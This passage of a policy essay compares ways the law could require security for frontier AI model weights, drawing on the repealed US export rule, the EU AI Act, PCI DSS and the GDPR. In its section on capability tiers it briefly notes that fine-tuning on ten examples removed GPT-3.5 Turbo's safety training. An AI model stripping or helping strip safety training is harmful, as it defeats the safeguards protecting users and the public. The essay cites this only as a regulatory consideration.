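Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not repeal the rule, although many people thought it had. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS (2026) described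 the replacement as a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers.

When Commerce called the old policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", it was criticising the framework as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that the security list was bad. There is also no evidence that the list worked, because Commerce dropped the rule before any company had to comply.

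### Delegation and delay in Europe

Since the 1980s, the European Union's product legislation has generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. A law on lifts, for example, requires them to be safe, and a committee of engineers works out how to test the brakes. The AI Act follows this pattern, so delegation is a well-supported explanation for why it names so few controls.

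That doesn't explain American law. California's SB 53 also lets developers choose their own safeguards, though it isn't part of any comparable system. BIS cited an existing catalogue in the export rule, which shows that a regulator doesn't have to write every control itself or wait for a committee.

Late standards only partly explain why the law names so few controls. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. But the draft closest to completion, prEN 18282, would not have told a frontier developer how to guard its weights even if it had appeared on time, because it supports only the duties for high-risk systems and leaves out conventional security.

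Perhaps legislators also had nothing suitable to cite. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, weeks after RAND published its report on weights. More than a year later, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, still described guidelines for AI security as "often very high-level" and saw a need for ones that assessors could apply consistently. This explanation fits the timing, but it accounts only for the law's lack of controls written for AI. SP 800-53 had existed for years, and legislators could have required its ordinary controls on access and encryption.

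### Different attackers and little evidence

One list for every company would be too weak for some and too expensive for others. The small firm that sells an assistant to insurers has no reason to build a windowless server room, while a developer of unreleased frontier weights may need far more than that. RAND set out five levels because the defences that stop an amateur won't stop a state.

But this is only an argument against a single list. Differences between attackers don't rule out a graded one. NIST's catalogue already has low, moderate and high baselines. NIST's SP 800-172 adds enhanced requirements that federal agencies can put into contracts when a contractor handles sensitive information connected with a critical programme or high-value asset. The export rule applied its list only above a threshold. Differences between attackers may have influenced the EU when it dropped SL3 from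 the Code of Practice, but that is conjecture.

Evidence is scarce. RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, and companies that suffer a theft have good reasons to keep the details private. The claim that this shortage discouraged legislators from naming controls is again a guess, and there is good reason to doubt it, because BIS named dozens of controls in January 2025 with no better data.

### Payment cards and personal data

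Older security rules show what happens under each approach. The major card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a detailed list of requirements for businesses that handle card data. The current version normally requires passwords of at least 12 characters, critical software updates within a month, and logs that go back a year. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts, and Nevada law requires businesses that accept cards to follow it.

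A list of controls suits card numbers because a stolen number is useful to the same kind of criminal whether it came from a bakery or an airline. Model weights vary far more, from a public file that anyone can download to an unreleased model that a state might try for years to obtain. The card companies also have a direct interest in preventing fraud and can refuse to deal with a careless business, whereas much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who have no contract with the developer.

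Since version 4, even this list has allowed businesses to replace many of the prescribed methods with their own, as long as they meet the stated objective and an assessor tests the result.

The evidence on whether PCI DSS prevents breaches is weak in both directions. The American retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, and within weeks thieves began an attack that took the details of about 40 million cards. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined in ten years was fully compliant at the time. This is weak support for the list because few companies are fully compliant on any given day, an investigator who arrives after a break-in is likely to find something wrong, and Verizon sells security services. A sound study would compare similar companies with and without particular controls, but this would be very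 hard for frontier models because so few companies develop them.

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, instead requires "appropriate" security for personal data, given the risk, the cost and the state of the art. It mentions encryption and regular testing but requires them only where appropriate. It already covers some AI training data, such as patient letters that a clinic uses to train an adapter.

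Regulators and courts have gradually clarified what "appropriate" means. After a 2018 attack on British Airways, the British regulator fined the company £20 million under the GDPR and named measures the airline could have used, including multi-factor login, tighter access rights and simulated attacks. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that a company's measures were inappropriate, but that the company has to prove they were appropriate.

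Thousands of organisations can learn from such decisions and correct mistakes for which others were fined. This would work less well for weights. If only 5 to 15 companies have to comply with Article 55, regulators will decide few cases, and the first one that others can learn from may come only after a model has been stolen and can't be recovered.

### One developer under four kinds of law

Proposals for the law fall roughly into four groups. If an inspector found that 40 of a developer's employees could copy its best model, that would be 20 more than RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) allows.

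| Kind of law | What the inspector has to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum controls, with a limit of 20 | Are there more than 20? | A breach |
| Duty of result with freedom of means | Is the protection as a whole good enough? | Depends on the other safeguards |
| Tiers tied to capability, with a limit of 20 for the highest tier | Is the model in that tier? | A breach only if it is |
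| Overlay on an existing catalogue | What number did the overlay or the company enter? | A breach only if the number is below 40 |

### Fixed minimum controls

BIS took this position in the export rule, at least for weights stored abroad. Under the rule, these weights "must be stored on dedicated devices", which leaves little room for argument. An inspector who finds another company's data on the same machine has found a violation of the rule, whatever the developer believes about its attackers.

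This lets a regulator act before a theft, which matters more for weights than for most other assets because the theft cannot be undone. A legal minimum also binds companies that would rather not volunteer. CSET (2025) reported that Meta had said it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support. Meta must still provide adequate security under the AI Act, but it never promised to keep the Code's register of copies.

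Companies may do only what is on a fixed list, and fixed lists go out of date. A company could have met every requirement in the export rule even if any of its engineers could rewrite the system prompt. In mid-2024, confidential computing was not ready for production use with large models, so a law that required it would have been impossible to obey, but one that left it out might soon have been outdated.

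Supporters can answer that a minimum doesn't have to include every useful measure. A register of all copies will make sense as long as models consist of files. Regulators can also accept a substitute if the company proves that it works, as PCI DSS allows. This answer is convincing for a short list, but much less so for one as long as the export rule's, because the company would have to justify many exceptions and the regulator would have to judge them all.

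### A duty of result with freedom of means

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley's commentary on NIST's draft SP 800-239, encourages companies to ask NIST for "adequate flexibility with respect to responsibilities and technical and operational obligations" and says NIST should remain "technology-neutral". Wiley helps companies submit comments to NIST, so it has a commercial interest. The commentary doesn't propose a duty to accompany this flexibility, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate protection but leaves the method open.

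Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and they can change a defence in a week, while amending a law may take years. One company might protect its weights by giving almost no one access to them, while another might let many researchers use them through an interface that releases very little data. Both could be safe, but a rule written for the first company might force the second to weaken a good design.

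But when the law lets developers choose their own controls, it is hard to tell good security from luck. A developer with poor security may go years without a known theft, and its regulator can object only by arguing over what "adequate" means. Companies' record of setting their own limits is not encouraging either, since CSET reports that assessments of frontier developers found almost none had defined how much risk they considered acceptable.

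One reply, drawn from the GDPR, is to make the company prove that its measures are good enough. Article 55 already requires this of companies that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard. CSET thinks the Code will indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission expects from these companies. If so, the Code's measures could become an informal minimum, although a company that fell short of them could still argue its case. This approach depends on whether the AI Office has enough specialists to challenge what companies tell it.

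### Tiers tied to what a model can do

The Code of Practice already uses tiers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. CSET explains that companies must define these tiers in advance and that the tiers must be "measurable and based on model capabilities". The same principle could determine how much security a model needs. A model that can help a beginner build a weapon would need stronger protection than one that summarises meetings, even if both cost the same to train.

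This would concentrate spending where a theft would do the most harm. Defining the tiers in advance also prevents a company from lowering its standards when a launch date approaches. CSET makes this point about risk in general, and it applies equally to security work that could delay a release, such as finishing a new storage system.

Legislators have mostly used training computation as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. Gomes objects that this misses fine-tuning: "the modifications that matter most fall below the line of regulatory visibility." A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on ten examples of 500 tokens, repeated five times, takes about 1.5 × 10^17 operations. That is several hundred million times less than the export rule's threshold of 10^26, but ten examples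 were enough to remove the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The export rule also let authorised data centres abroad fine-tune a controlled model with up to a quarter of the computation used to train the original.

The obvious remedy is to test what a model can do, both before and after fine-tuning, but a developer can't fully test a model before training it. By then the weights and the checkpoints saved during training already exist, and a thief could use any of them. Developers would therefore have to predict the tier before training starts and protect the model accordingly. They could relax the protection if the finished model proved weaker than expected, which is much safer than adding protection afterwards.

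### An overlay on an existing catalogue

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends "starting from a proven baseline" and adapting it. It applies widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, to data centres in which a single company trains frontier models. It finds that these standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context", although they have proved effective in the ordinary data centres and company networks they were written for.

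NIST's own staff are more optimistic about how much carries over. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". They matched model poisoning with 11 existing entries from the catalogue, among them least privilege, change control and integrity checks. A company that uses the catalogue would have to extend familiar procedures to its model files, but its assessors would already know how to test those procedures. The US Defense Department takes a similar approach in its CIO's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which includes tables of security priorities for cybersecurity staff and for the data scientists and engineers who build a system.

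The most serious objection comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's own analysis. Ordinary network security assumes that a company can inspect traffic at certain points, such as a firewall between two departments. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data over a special internal network, often with no point where a device could inspect it, and adding the words "model weights" to a firewall control doesn't solve that problem. The think tank replies that companies should record where a control doesn't fit and what they do instead. For example, they could restrict and monitor the systems that manage the chips, and treat checkpoint storage as highly privileged. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion that a catalogue is supposed to reduce.

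There is also disagreement about which baseline to start from. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) uses the moderate baseline, the think tank recommends the high one, and the export rule used FedRAMP High with additions. The choices differ partly because NIST's outline covers predictive models. For unreleased frontier weights, the high baseline is the better starting point, though it was not designed to stop a determined state attacker.

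A voluntary overlay would not bind anyone, although Wiley points out that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. A legislator could speed this up by choosing the baseline, filling in the most important blanks and making the result compulsory for certain models.

### How much the law should name

The export rule combined these approaches, using a threshold to select the models, a catalogue for general security and a few fixed controls for the weights. The threshold was crude and the catalogue was long, but the structure was sound.

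The case for naming a control in law is strongest when the control is cheap, works against nearly every attacker and is easy to check for. A register of all copies of the weights meets these conditions, as do individual permission for each person who may copy them, a hash check whenever a server loads them and a log of every fine-tuning run. If one of these controls turned out to be useless, companies would have spent little on it.

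A regulator should be more cautious about setting numbers, because the right limit on outgoing data depends on the size of the model, and the right number of people with access depends on the attackers and on how the company works. It could put such values in an annex that it reviews every year or two, with stricter values for more capable models. Where possible, it could use a formula that accounts for the size of the model, like the export rule's six-month test.

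A general duty to protect the system prompt and fine-tuning account is probably enough for an ordinary business such as the bank. The bank can restore a prompt or withdraw an adapter, and it already has reasons to avoid quoting the wrong fees. Fixed rules would make more sense for a provider whose single prompt reaches millions of people, since one unauthorised change can affect all of them before anyone restores the old text.
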